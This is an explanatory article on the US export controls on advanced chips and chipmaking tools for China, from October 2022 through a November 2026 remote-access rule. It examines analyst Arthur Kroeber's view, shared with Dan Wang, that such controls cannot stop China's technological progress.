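# Arthur Kroeber's reading of the October 2022 US chip and AI export controls on China

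## What did the October 2022 controls restrict, and how have they changed?

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, the machines that make advanced chips and American expertise in chipmaking. Export controls require a government licence, which is often refused, before a product, software or know-how can go to a given country or buyer. The new controls covered all of China, whereas earlier US controls on high-end chips had mostly singled out particular Chinese buyers, such as military research centres. Arthur Kroeber, an analyst of the Chinese economy, argues that controls of this kind cannot stop China's technological progress.

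Kroeber approaches the subject from economics, not engineering or defence. He covered Asian economies as a journalist for 15 years, then co-founded Dragonomics, a China research service, in Beijing in 2002. It merged with the firm Gavekal in 2011, and he has led research for the combined business since, according to Gavekal's *Arthur Kroeber* page. Oxford University Press published his book *China's Economy: What Everyone Needs to Know* in 2016 and a second edition in 2020. Gavekal is a financial services firm in Hong Kong, according to NYU Stern's *Arthur Kroeber* profile, and its clients are investors who want to know where Chinese industry is heading.

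### The sliding scale and its end

Before 2022, US policy was to stay about two nodes ahead of China in chipmaking. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres, and a smaller number means a more advanced process. When the leading factories moved to the next node, the United States allowed China to have more advanced technology too.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, publicly abandoned this policy three weeks before the new rules came out. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) called it a "sliding scale" and said that it no longer suited the strategic environment. He argued that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies, including advanced logic and memory chips. He also said the restrictions that Washington and its allies had placed on Russia earlier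 that year showed that export controls could not only prevent sales but also harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its military.

Sullivan spoke of a lead over China without naming a level that China should never pass, but the October rules set fixed numerical thresholds, with no schedule for raising them as the frontier advanced. In *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), the law firm Covington treated the rules as the approach that Sullivan's speech had previewed.

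### The rules of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) sets out the controls. Its parts make most sense together, because each one blocks a way that a Chinese buyer could have got around the others.

**AI chips.** BIS required a licence for any chip that reached both of two thresholds, one for processing power and one for interconnect, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS measured processing power by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip reaches if it performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations or 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The interconnect threshold was 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips working together. Nvidia's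 A100, then a standard chip for that work, only just met both thresholds, with a processing power of 4,992 and an interconnect rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that China could therefore still buy powerful chips meant for single machines, such as games consoles. BIS reviewed licence applications for the covered chips under a "presumption of denial", so the rule was a licence requirement in law but close to a ban in practice. It also covered computers and circuit boards containing those chips.

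A buyer without access to the best chips could try wiring together many weaker ones, so BIS also restricted chips based on their use in supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of 100 petaflops or more in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. An exporter who knew that a chip was going into such a machine in China needed a licence, even if the chip was an ordinary processor far below the AI-chip threshold. The usual exemption for replacement parts did not apply.

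**Chipmaking tools.** Neither control would have stopped China from making advanced chips at home, so BIS also went after the factories. It set a threshold for each of the main kinds of chip:

- logic chips, which do the calculating: a node of 16/14 nanometres or less, or any non-planar transistor design (one in which the transistor rises above the surface of the silicon);
- NAND chips, which store data long term: 128 layers or more;
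- DRAM chips, which serve as working memory: 18 nanometres or less, measured as half the spacing between repeated features.

Suppliers now needed a licence to send certain advanced machines anywhere in China. If a factory was over one of the thresholds, they needed a licence to send it any item under US export jurisdiction, even ordinary ones. CSIS gave the example of SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, which had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel. Its 14-nanometre plant lost access even to older equipment that other Chinese factories could still buy. Suppliers who did not know what a Chinese factory made also needed a licence to send it chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology on the US control list.

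Because China could still build its own chipmaking tools, BIS also required a licence for American parts and other items used to develop or produce such tools there. It treated some foreign companies' plants in China more leniently. If the owner had its headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries, officials would consider applications for the controlled machines and for supplies to advanced factories case by case.

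**Support by US persons.** BIS required US citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before shipping machines made abroad with little or no American technology to a Chinese factory over the thresholds, helping someone else ship them, or servicing them once installed. Controls on goods do not cover such machines or an engineer's labour.

A 2018 statute lets the government control Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction, but ordinarily only if they know their work contributes to a weapons programme. BIS gave public notice that work on advanced Chinese chips could contribute to one, so it required the licence even when the person could not tell what the chips were for. The requirement matters because advanced tools, as CSIS explained, need the supplier's staff on site for advice, fault-finding and repair. A factory that loses those people may have to slow down or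 stop, whatever equipment it already owns.

**Goods made abroad.** Much of the world's advanced chip production is outside the United States, above all in Taiwan. If the controls had covered only exports from the United States, a Chinese firm could have designed an AI chip and had a Taiwanese factory make it. To prevent this, BIS used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. It wrote two new versions of the rule, one for advanced computing chips and one for supercomputers, and widened an existing version for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the US government's register of restricted parties.

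The version for advanced chips works through a chain of tests:

1. Is the foreign-made item the direct product of specified US software or technology, or of a plant whose major equipment is?
2. Is it a chip over the AI-chip thresholds, or a computer containing one?
3. Does the seller know that it is going to China, or into something bound for China?

A sale that meets every test needs a US licence, wherever the seller is. Nearly every seller meets the first test. CSIS found that the three leading suppliers of chip-design software all had their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States, and that no advanced chip factory anywhere could do without American equipment. The rule also stopped non-American competitors from selling China the chips that Nvidia no longer could. CSIS concluded that it prevented the 28 listed organisations from having chips of any kind made abroad.

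The restrictions on tools took effect on 7 October, those on US persons on 12 October, and those on AI chips, supercomputers and foreign-made goods on 21 October. Until 7 April 2023, a temporary licence let companies from outside China keep using Chinese plants to assemble and test chips for customers elsewhere. BIS expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, about 1,600 of them from the chip controls.

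### Changes from 2023 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended the chip controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia had meanwhile released the A800, which had the same processing power as the A100 but an interconnect of 400 gigabytes per second, which put it outside the 2022 rule. The amendment dropped the interconnect condition. A score of 4,800 on processing power, which BIS now called total processing performance (TPP), was enough to bring a chip under control, and a lower score could be enough if the chip had high processing power for its area. From 17 November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated.

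The next large revision took effect on 2 December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the foreign direct product rule again, this time to chipmaking tools made abroad. It also added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

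In its last days, the Biden administration went further with the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which set up licensing for advanced AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) records that the rule also controlled, for the first time, the weights of closed AI models, meaning the learned numbers that make up an unpublished model. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half.

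The administration changed its policy on Nvidia's H20 without changing any published threshold. Nvidia had designed the chip for China to stay under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, and in July it said it would grant such licences. BIS can impose a requirement on a single firm by letter, as it did with Nvidia and AMD in the weeks before October 2022.

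On 30 September 2025, BIS also published a rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule from 10 November 2025, and the suspension was set to last until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

### The H200 and remote access

The largest loosening came on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chips within these limits, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, still need a licence. The new TPP limit is more than four times the 4,800 at which control began in 2022.

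The softer review comes with strict conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The softer review applies only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial remained for chips going to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country.

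Some exporters seem to have wondered whether that last restriction still applied after the collapse of the diffusion rule, which had moved it to a different part of the regulations. On 31 May 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the requirement dated from 2023 and remained in force.

Chinese companies could still use chips they could not import by renting computing time from data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on this on 15 November 2026 in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It took effect on 19 November. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster,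 an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12,000,000 TPP of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. The same limit covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. An H200 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, and the rule also covers a facility that takes on Chinese customers after its chips have arrived.

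The same rule required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying customers headquartered in the US. It gave chip factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a controlled AI chip. It also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

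Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend since 2022 towards broader controls, "albeit in fits and starts". That description fits the rules on foreign-made goods and remote access fairly well, but it fits the chip restrictions less well, since the January 2026 rule made it possible to export chips far above the original limit.

Both rules are in force as of December 2026. BIS is taking comments on the remote-access rule until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. House records show that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD processors between December 2025 and May 2026, with the entries marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Some licensed chips shipped later in the year. Nvidia has since stopped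 shipping its licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, and has left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

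## What did Kroeber think the controls were meant to do?

Kroeber has become associated with the view that in October 2022 the United States went from trying to slow China's technological progress to trying to cap it at a fixed technical level, which China was never to pass however far the frontier moved. No public interview or essay of his appears to state this view. When he describes American aims in his own words, he speaks of slowing, constraining or containing China and mentions no fixed level. The distinction still helps in judging whether the policy failed, because steady Chinese production well past the thresholds would show that a cap had failed, while continued progress alone would not show that an effort to slow China had.

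### Slowing and capping

If the best available computing power doubles every two years, a rival kept four years behind always has a quarter of it, but the rival's own power also doubles every two years. If the rival is instead capped at the 2022 frontier, its power stays fixed and its share of the frontier halves every two years.

| Year | Frontier | Rival kept four years behind | Rival capped at the 2022 frontier |
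|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 0.25 (a quarter) | 1 (all of it) |
| 2024 | 2 | 0.5 (a quarter) | 1 (a half) |
| 2026 | 4 | 1 (a quarter) | 1 (a quarter) |
| 2028 | 8 | 2 (a quarter) | 1 (an eighth) |

In this example, the cap is the looser policy until 2026 and the stricter one from then on. The actual threshold for making logic chips was strict from the start because it was well behind the frontier. Intel had begun mass production at 14 nanometres eight years before the rules came out.

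The two policies also need different instruments. A government that only wants to keep its rival behind can sell it older chips and tolerate some progress in its factories. A cap fails if the rival finds any way around it, most obviously by making the chips itself. Washington had already met this problem with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, when it used the foreign direct product rule to restrict Huawei's purchases of foreign-made chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) explained that this restriction mattered only as long as China could not make cutting-edge chips itself, so the United States also had to hold back Chinese chipmaking.

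Banning only chip exports could even help Chinese producers. CSIS explained the reasoning and considered it sound. Chinese designers of AI chips could not win customers from Nvidia and AMD because their chips were worse, and they could not improve them enough because they had too few customers. A ban on American chips gives them those customers. Controls on chipmaking tools are the natural response because designers with plenty of orders still need a factory that can fill them.

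CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* extends the same logic to the components China would need to build its own chipmaking machines. It describes the series of restrictions from 2022 to 2024 as an attempt to trap China in a "technological cul-de-sac", which is close to a cap.

### Kroeber's own words

In July 2023, nine months after the rules came out, Kroeber said on American public radio that the Chinese had concluded that the United States wanted to slow their growth and technological development, and to rely on China less (Texas Public Radio, *Treasury Secretary Yellen heads to China in the latest attempt*, 2023). He did not say whether he shared this view.

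Kroeber came closer to sharing the Chinese view of American intentions in *Why China's manufacturing economy is dominating*, a June 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that Trump's trade war and Biden's export controls had convinced Chinese leaders that the United States wanted to "prohibit, constrain our technological rise". Later he called the Chinese view somewhat paranoid, but also "to a significant degree justified but not entirely", without saying which parts were justified.

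Near the end of the interview, Kroeber gave his own view that the Trump administration, and to some degree the Biden administration before it, believed an alliance of countries could contain China, as in the Cold War. Containment sounds more like a cap than a lag, but he was talking about trade and alliances in general and did not mention chips at that point.

Kroeber comes closest to describing a ceiling when he responds to a bargain that Patel proposed, in which China would have free rein in solar power, electric vehicles and batteries while the United States would dominate AI and semiconductors. Kroeber replied that no strategy was viable if it expected China to accept "arbitrary limits on what it can do", since Americans would never accept such limits themselves. He was judging this hypothetical deal rather than the October 2022 rules, and he said nothing about what officials had intended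 in 2022.

His other main statement is in *The Real China Model* (2025), a *Foreign Affairs* essay he wrote with Dan Wang, an analyst of Chinese technology. They write that US officials saw how much China depended on Western chips and chipmaking equipment, and "gambled" that a full blockade would "severely slow China's technological engine". They warn that simply trying to slow China down will not work.

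This should not be read as a change of mind, since there is no earlier statement by Kroeber about a cap. The wording is also loose, as "full blockade" overstates rules that left China free to buy most kinds of chip. The "engine" is the whole of Chinese technology, including electric cars and drones, so a cap on chips could be a means of slowing it, though the sentence does not assert a cap.

The essay's chronology fits less well with the view attributed to Kroeber. Wang and Kroeber date the gamble to Trump's first term and say Biden kept and then tightened the restrictions. By that account, the October 2022 controls tightened an existing policy without changing its aim.

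### Other accounts of the aim

Gregory Allen, who wrote the October 2022 CSIS analysis of the controls, is the first-hand source whose wording comes closest to the view attributed to Kroeber. Allen told The Wire China that the goal was "not just to slow the pace of China's technological advancement", and that the logic of the controls reversed decades of American policy. He also called them narrow in one sense, because the chips they covered made up only about 1% of the world market.

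US officials stressed that the controls were narrow, calling their approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a small number of technologies. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen defended the curbs as "targeted measures" when she visited Beijing in July 2023, while China's leaders complained that they were meant to hurt the country's young technology industries. Kroeber regarded Yellen as a significant moderating influence on US policy behind the scenes, so her account may have been milder than some of her colleagues would have given.

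"Small yard" and "cap" are compatible, because the government can restrict only a few technologies and still limit how far China advances in them. The officials' claim that the yard is small is easier to challenge. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) draws lessons from CoCom, the body through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. One lesson is that such regimes expand over time. The American controls have expanded since 2022 to cover high-bandwidth memory, more foreign-made tools and the renting of computing power abroad, although the government has eased its treatment of the H200.

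Jon Bateman, a technology analyst, saw a broader aim than the officials did. In an interview on Iowa Public Radio (2023), he described a "quasi-containment strategy" meant to impair China's technological development broadly. This is probably the closest match to what Kroeber said about containment two years later.

The research firm Rhodium Group thought the October package had two aims, to slow China's progress in high-performance computing and to freeze its semiconductor industry in place. This fits the rules better than "slow" or "freeze" does alone. The AI-chip thresholds limited the performance of each chip but not the number of chips, and until the 2023 amendment Chinese firms could buy the A800, which had a slower interconnect. They could therefore keep adding computing power, though it was more expensive and difficult. The tool controls applied to factories and set the level at which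 production was to stop.

Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, writing in Lawfare, similarly took the main goal of the tool controls to be freezing China's production of logic chips short of the 16/14-nanometre generation. But they pointed out that Dutch and Japanese citizens working for non-American companies could still repair and maintain the same machines in Chinese factories. If allied engineers kept those factories running, the United States could not maintain that limit for long on its own.

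"Freeze" may be too weak a word for what the controls were meant to do to China's logic chip industry. Rasser and Wolf thought the controls were also designed to weaken the industry's ability to develop its technology further at those levels. If the controls had worked as written, SMIC would have struggled even to keep making 14-nanometre chips.

So "cap" describes the controls on chipmaking well, but the controls on AI chips only partly. The idea of a cap is also an inference from how BIS built the rules. In the speech that introduced the new policy, Sullivan called for the largest possible lead, which doesn't require a cap because a lead can grow while both sides advance.

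### Why Washington wanted the controls

Kroeber has said more about motives than about targets. In response to Patel's proposed bargain, he asked why Washington agreed on both blocking technology exports to China and keeping Chinese companies from investing in the United States. His short answer was that many people in Washington see any modern factory as a machine for producing data, and worry about where the data goes and who benefits from it.

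Kroeber said that thirty or forty years ago, governments could sort technologies into civilian ones, a few military ones and a small group with both uses, which they controlled carefully. Now, he said, almost any technology has some military use. He called the resulting concern legitimate, but he would prefer to allow Chinese investment under careful regulation.

The worry about data explains the barriers to Chinese investment better than it explains the chip controls. A Chinese car plant in Ohio might send information about Americans or their suppliers back to China, but an Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre would not. The argument about military uses applies to both policies.

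Kroeber's explanation also overlaps with the government's case. The week after the rules came out, the Commerce Department official Thea Kendler said that China could use AI to strengthen its military, support surveillance and undermine democratic government, according to AJOT's *Biden's chip export controls designed to give US an advantage, official says*. Kendler partly blamed China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which seeks to remove the barriers between military and civilian research and industry. Kroeber's explanation would hold even if Beijing gave up that policy, because he thinks the problem lies in the technology itself. His explanation also suggests that it would be hard to keep the controls to a "small yard", because if nearly everything has a military use, officials cannot use that criterion to decide what to restrict.

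Kroeber thinks there is a political motive beneath the practical ones. He told Patel that Americans see the Second World War and the Cold War as victories for an alliance of democracies, after which the world was supposed to converge on one system. China does not fit this account because it has succeeded under a party that still calls itself communist. In his view, US elites have never become comfortable with the idea that China's political system is legitimate, and he expects the difficulties between the two countries to last until they do. He offered this as an explanation of the whole relationship and did not apply it to the chip rules in particular.

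Kroeber does not think a different government in Beijing would remove the conflict. He said that every Chinese government since the mid-nineteenth century has tried to advance technologically as fast as possible and to meet the country's core needs from its own production. A successful replacement for the Communist Party would probably do the same. If he is right, an American policy of holding back Chinese technology would conflict with the aims of any Chinese government, including an elected one.

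Kroeber also thinks American politicians are partly scapegoating China for problems that come from their own failure to redistribute income and help people who lost out as the economy changed. This may help explain why hostility to China has support in both parties, but not why BIS chose advanced chips, which the military argument explains better.

### Kroeber on the later changes

Kroeber doubted in 2025 that the Trump administration had a settled aim. He told Patel that he expected very little from its negotiations with China, because the American side had a collection of grievances that did not add up to a coherent agenda. He was speaking about trade talks in general, but his remark is a reason for caution about attributing a single purpose to US policy after January 2025.

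He and Wang mention Trump's relaxation of the chip controls only in an aside. They write that Trump had recently lifted restrictions on Nvidia's "leading-edge" AI chips, and they place this straight after a remark about companies that recovered from sanctions with the help of Washington lawyers and lobbyists. The placement suggests that they saw it as another case of business pressure weakening the controls. "Leading-edge" is a generous description of the chip, the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2023 limits.

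That autumn he commented on a change in the other direction, the September 2025 rule covering companies at least half owned by listed parties. The China Speakers Bureau, an agency that represents him, summarises his comments in the *South China Morning Post*. He said that the United States had quietly curtailed exports to China while trade talks and a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping were on the agenda. According to the summary, the effects became clear when the Dutch government seized control of the chip firm Nexperia on 30 September. BIS suspended the rule in November.

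With the H200 decision of January 2026, the level at which BIS presumes it will refuse a licence for chips sold to China had risen more than fourfold in a little over three years. In the worked example above, the frontier would only have tripled in that time. A limit that rises that fast works like the old sliding scale rather than a cap. Each sale still needs a licence, however, and the decision did not change the controls on chipmaking tools, so any remaining cap is mainly on what China can make for itself.

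It is uncertain whether Washington will keep to that. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a choice between making deals with China over the controls and strictly enforcing the controls on chips and compute. They think a middle path is more likely than either.

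## Why does Kroeber think the controls cannot stop China's progress?

Kroeber expects Chinese technology to keep advancing whether Washington bargains over the controls or enforces them strictly. The controls take away particular inputs, such as an Nvidia chip or an American machine. But he thinks China's strength lies in its infrastructure, its industrial workforce and the fierce competition among its companies, which no foreign government can withhold. Companies that lose an American supplier invest in Chinese substitutes, and the state tolerates years of losses until some of these work.

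The 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Wang and Kroeber makes this argument most fully, so most of it is as much Wang's as Kroeber's. They conclude that however much pressure the United States applies, it "will not break China's industrial and technological system". Even if they are right, the controls could still set that system back by years.

### What the controls leave in place

Wang and Kroeber think China's success rests partly on "deep infrastructure", their term for the networks and skills that support many industries at once. Examples are transport, digital networks, electricity and an industrial workforce of more than 70 million people. They accept the usual explanation, that Beijing chose certain industries, subsidised them heavily and helped companies copy foreign technology, but consider it incomplete.

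Electricity matters most for AI, because data centres use so much of it. China adds roughly the United Kingdom's entire power supply every year, and it now generates more electricity than the United States and the European Union combined. Wang and Kroeber count this cheap supply as an advantage that Chinese AI companies have over their American competitors. It helps companies that have to run older, less efficient chips, because they can afford the extra power, but it is less useful to companies that cannot get enough chips of any kind.

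The workforce matters because of what Wang and Kroeber call process knowledge, the hands-on knowledge people gain by making things. Workers who have it can keep improving a product and carry their skills into new industries. A factory worker in Shenzhen might assemble iPhones one year and Huawei phones the next, then move on to drones or car batteries. Wang and Kroeber think foreigners underestimate China partly because process knowledge is hard to measure, although this also makes their claim hard to test.

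Wang and Kroeber mainly illustrate this by comparing two phone makers that wanted to build electric cars. Xiaomi, then worth $80 billion, announced in 2021 that it would invest $10 billion in them. It produced its first car in 2024, and a year later it set the electric-vehicle record at the Nürburgring, a German racetrack. Apple began considering a car in 2014, when it had a market value of $600 billion and $40 billion in cash, and gave up after ten years. They attribute the difference to the battery partners, electronics suppliers and experienced workers that Xiaomi had around it.

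Kroeber's own history of the Chinese car industry gives a reason to doubt that the lesson carries over to chips. He told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that from the early 1990s Beijing made foreign carmakers form joint ventures with Chinese companies, hoping the local partners would learn to compete. After 25 years the partners were barely closer to competing, and he said the policy had "failed massively". China succeeded by switching to electric vehicles, a technology few others were working on.

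Advanced chips look more like the petrol engine, because China is trying to catch up with established companies in their own field. Kroeber does not make this comparison. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and National Security Council official, thinks Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. He discusses how AI chips differ from the industries China has already localised in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

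### Why Beijing keeps paying

Kroeber has compared the Chinese state to a venture capitalist since at least October 2021, when ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank, published his essay "Taking On China's 'Venture Capitalist State'". He told Patel that China resembles a venture fund that will lose huge sums for a long time, on the assumption that a few successes will pay for the failures. Estimates of subsidies for electric vehicles and their suppliers range from $200 billion to $300 billion, and for years the money earned little return. Kroeber doubted that China had needed to spend so much but could not say whether a smaller sum would have had the same effect.

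Kroeber contrasted Beijing's patience with the American reaction to Solyndra, a solar company that failed after receiving a government loan. Americans took one failure as proof that industrial policy does not work, whereas Beijing backed companies at every stage of solar production and tolerated long periods when nobody made money. Beijing has been similarly patient with semiconductors. They were among the ten industries in Made in China 2025, which Beijing announced in 2015, and Wang and Kroeber estimated the government's support for the plan at 1% to 2% of GDP a year.

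Kroeber attributes the results to competition as well as money. Chinese companies had to sell abroad, where they could not rely on political connections to protect their market share, and at home they competed with foreign companies and each other. He said that companies producing only for a closed domestic market have no incentive to keep up with technology elsewhere, and that this dooms policies of replacing imports.

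This part of his argument is in tension with his conclusion about controls. By banning sales of the best American AI chips to China, Washington gives Chinese chip designers the kind of sheltered market that he thinks makes companies complacent. Competition among these designers and demands from AI developers who have to compete with American models may make up for some of the lost pressure. But the export discipline that helped China in solar panels and batteries is much weaker in AI chips.

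The chip industry also shows how badly a state venture fund can go wrong. Wang and Kroeber write that the industry has received more than $100 billion in direct state support since 2014, that some projects were outright frauds, and that businesspeople and officials stole from others. More than a dozen senior figures, including the head of the national chip fund, have gone to prison for corruption since 2022. Kroeber's 2024 Brookings essay, *Unleashing "new quality productive forces"*, says that such government investment funds had led to widespread corruption and had arguably failed to meet the state's technology goals. Beijing had nevertheless just launched another semiconductor fund, worth $40 billion. This fits Kroeber's comparison, since a government that doesn't much mind losses will tolerate a good deal of theft.

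Slow economic growth could eventually make Beijing less patient. Kroeber told Patel that returns on investment in China were falling and that more companies could not cover the interest on their debts. He still expects the policy to continue, because China's leaders rank technology and self-sufficiency above growth. In his chapter of *China's Economic Slowdown and Its Impact on Trading Partners* (2025), a report he edited with Jonathon Marek, he predicts that China will succeed in many of its chosen industries but grow much more slowly than it could by supporting demand.

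### Did the controls backfire?

Kroeber thinks American pressure strengthened China's push for self-sufficiency, which it was meant to frustrate. He told Patel that the pressure was an "accelerant" that led Beijing to try harder to copy every core technology it bought from the United States and its allies. In his chapter, he writes that the trade war, sanctions and controls "cemented" the leadership's belief in self-sufficiency. Wang and Kroeber call the effect a "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into spending more on science.

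The chapter also reports that net new medium- and long-term bank lending to industry rose from 590 billion renminbi (about $85 billion) in 2019 to 4.8 trillion ($670 billion) in 2023. But much of that increase probably had domestic causes. Kroeber says Beijing also wanted a new source of growth because the property and infrastructure boom was running out, and it steered bank credit away from housing. The figures cover all of industry, so they do not show how much went to chips.

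The claim that the controls backfired is also in tension with Kroeber's belief that any Chinese government would pursue technological independence. He traces that ambition to China's defeats in the Opium Wars. If Beijing was going to seek self-sufficiency anyway, the controls can only have added some urgency.

The controls probably changed companies' behaviour more than the state's. A Chinese phone maker that could buy a good American chip had little reason to pay to develop a worse Chinese one, whatever Beijing wanted. Once Huawei lost access to American chips, it invested billions in replacing them, and Wang and Kroeber now count it among China's leading semiconductor innovators. Huawei's response is better evidence for a backlash than the lending figures, though Huawei is only one company, and an unusually capable one.

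### What the company cases show

Wang and Kroeber call the controls' results "mixed at best", but they give two examples of cut-offs that did serious damage. In 2018, the telecoms company ZTE and the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua nearly collapsed after losing American technology.

Their other examples are companies that recovered or grew:

- **Huawei** suffered badly after the Commerce Department sanctioned it in 2019, but its revenue was back at the 2019 level by 2024.
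- **SMIC** has doubled its revenue since the United States sanctioned it in 2020. It has also learned to make 7-nanometre chips, which observers had thought unlikely after the sanctions, though it remains far less profitable than TSMC, the Taiwanese industry leader.
- **DeepSeek** produced an AI reasoning model that, according to Wang and Kroeber, only a few companies could match, all of them in Silicon Valley.

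Washington acted against ZTE, Fujian Jinhua, Huawei and SMIC before October 2022, so these cases are mainly about sanctions on individual companies. They show how Chinese companies respond to losing American technology, but only the DeepSeek example is mainly about the countrywide controls on AI chips. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips are relevant to the controls on chipmaking tools, but Wang and Kroeber do not say whether the breakthrough came before or after those controls.

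A more serious weakness is that the companies' recovery does not show what would have happened without the sanctions. Huawei took five years to get back to where it started. If its revenue would otherwise have grown by, for illustration, 10% a year, it would have been about 60% higher in 2024 than it was. Judging whether the sanctions failed requires some assumption of this sort, and Wang and Kroeber do not supply one. They compare the companies with their position before the sanctions, so any return to growth looks like a defeat for Washington.

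SMIC's doubled revenue has the same problem. It is also weak evidence of progress in advanced chips, because SMIC could earn more by selling older types that the October rules still allowed it to make. The 7-nanometre chips are stronger evidence, since they are well past the 16/14-nanometre threshold at which the controls were supposed to stop Chinese factories. But a factory can master a process and still produce few usable chips at a high cost, and the essay gives no figures for yield or cost.

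The essay says that lawyers and lobbyists in Washington helped these companies recover. To the extent that they did, the recoveries are evidence that the US government relented, and do not show that controls would have failed if it hadn't.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built an excellent model while the controls were in force. Wang and Kroeber attribute its success to China's supply of talent, older chips, data and cheap electricity. But Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A800 until late 2023, so developers did not have to rely on those advantages alone. DeepSeek's success also does not show what it could have built with unlimited access to the best chips.

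In October 2022, when Wang was an analyst at Gavekal, he forecast that the controls would have a fairly large impact on China's advanced chipmaking. Nothing shows that Kroeber shared this forecast. It does not flatly contradict the later essay, since SMIC could have suffered a large setback and still reached 7 nanometres. But the essay never estimates how much time or output China lost, so readers cannot tell whether Wang thinks his forecast was wrong.

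Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that the controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. This position fits these cases better than the essay's unqualified statement that the controls are "ineffective".

### AI and the shortage of chips

In mid-2025 Wang and Kroeber estimated that Chinese language models were "at most, six months behind" the American leaders and catching up. Kroeber had been more cautious when he spoke to Patel that June. Patel asked how China could fail to dominate AI by 2035, given its ability to build power stations and expand production. Kroeber warned that the question was close to the limits of his competence and that he did not claim to understand AI very well. Patel also expected SMIC to match the chips in Nvidia's H100 within five to ten years, and thought the controls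 might still have done more good than harm. Kroeber did not address either point.

Kroeber thought the United States had "a fairly strong edge", for reasons unrelated to chips. He drew on Amar Bhidé's book *The Venturesome Economy*, which argues that innovation depends heavily on what consumers do with new products. If most of AI's economic value comes from applications, the advantage goes to companies that can try out ideas with customers all over the world. Kroeber thought China had closed itself off too much for its companies to do this. He also noted that DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou without help from a state programme, and that its success reportedly caused some unease in Beijing.

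Patel suggested that China could make up for its chip shortage by giving all its best chips to a single developer. Kroeber was confident that this would not happen, because Huawei, ByteDance, Xiaomi and Alibaba all have their own money and political connections, and even Beijing cannot force them to pool their resources. Patel said this made him less sure that China would win, because its limited computing power would be spread across several companies. Kroeber called that a fair point and said the question was how fast China could solve its chip problem, because a quick solution would remove the constraint.

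Kroeber concedes more here than he does anywhere in the essay. He accepts that the shortage of computing power will hold China back until it can make enough good chips, and he gives no date for that. If he is right, the controls can matter a great deal in the meantime, particularly if AI develops quickly.

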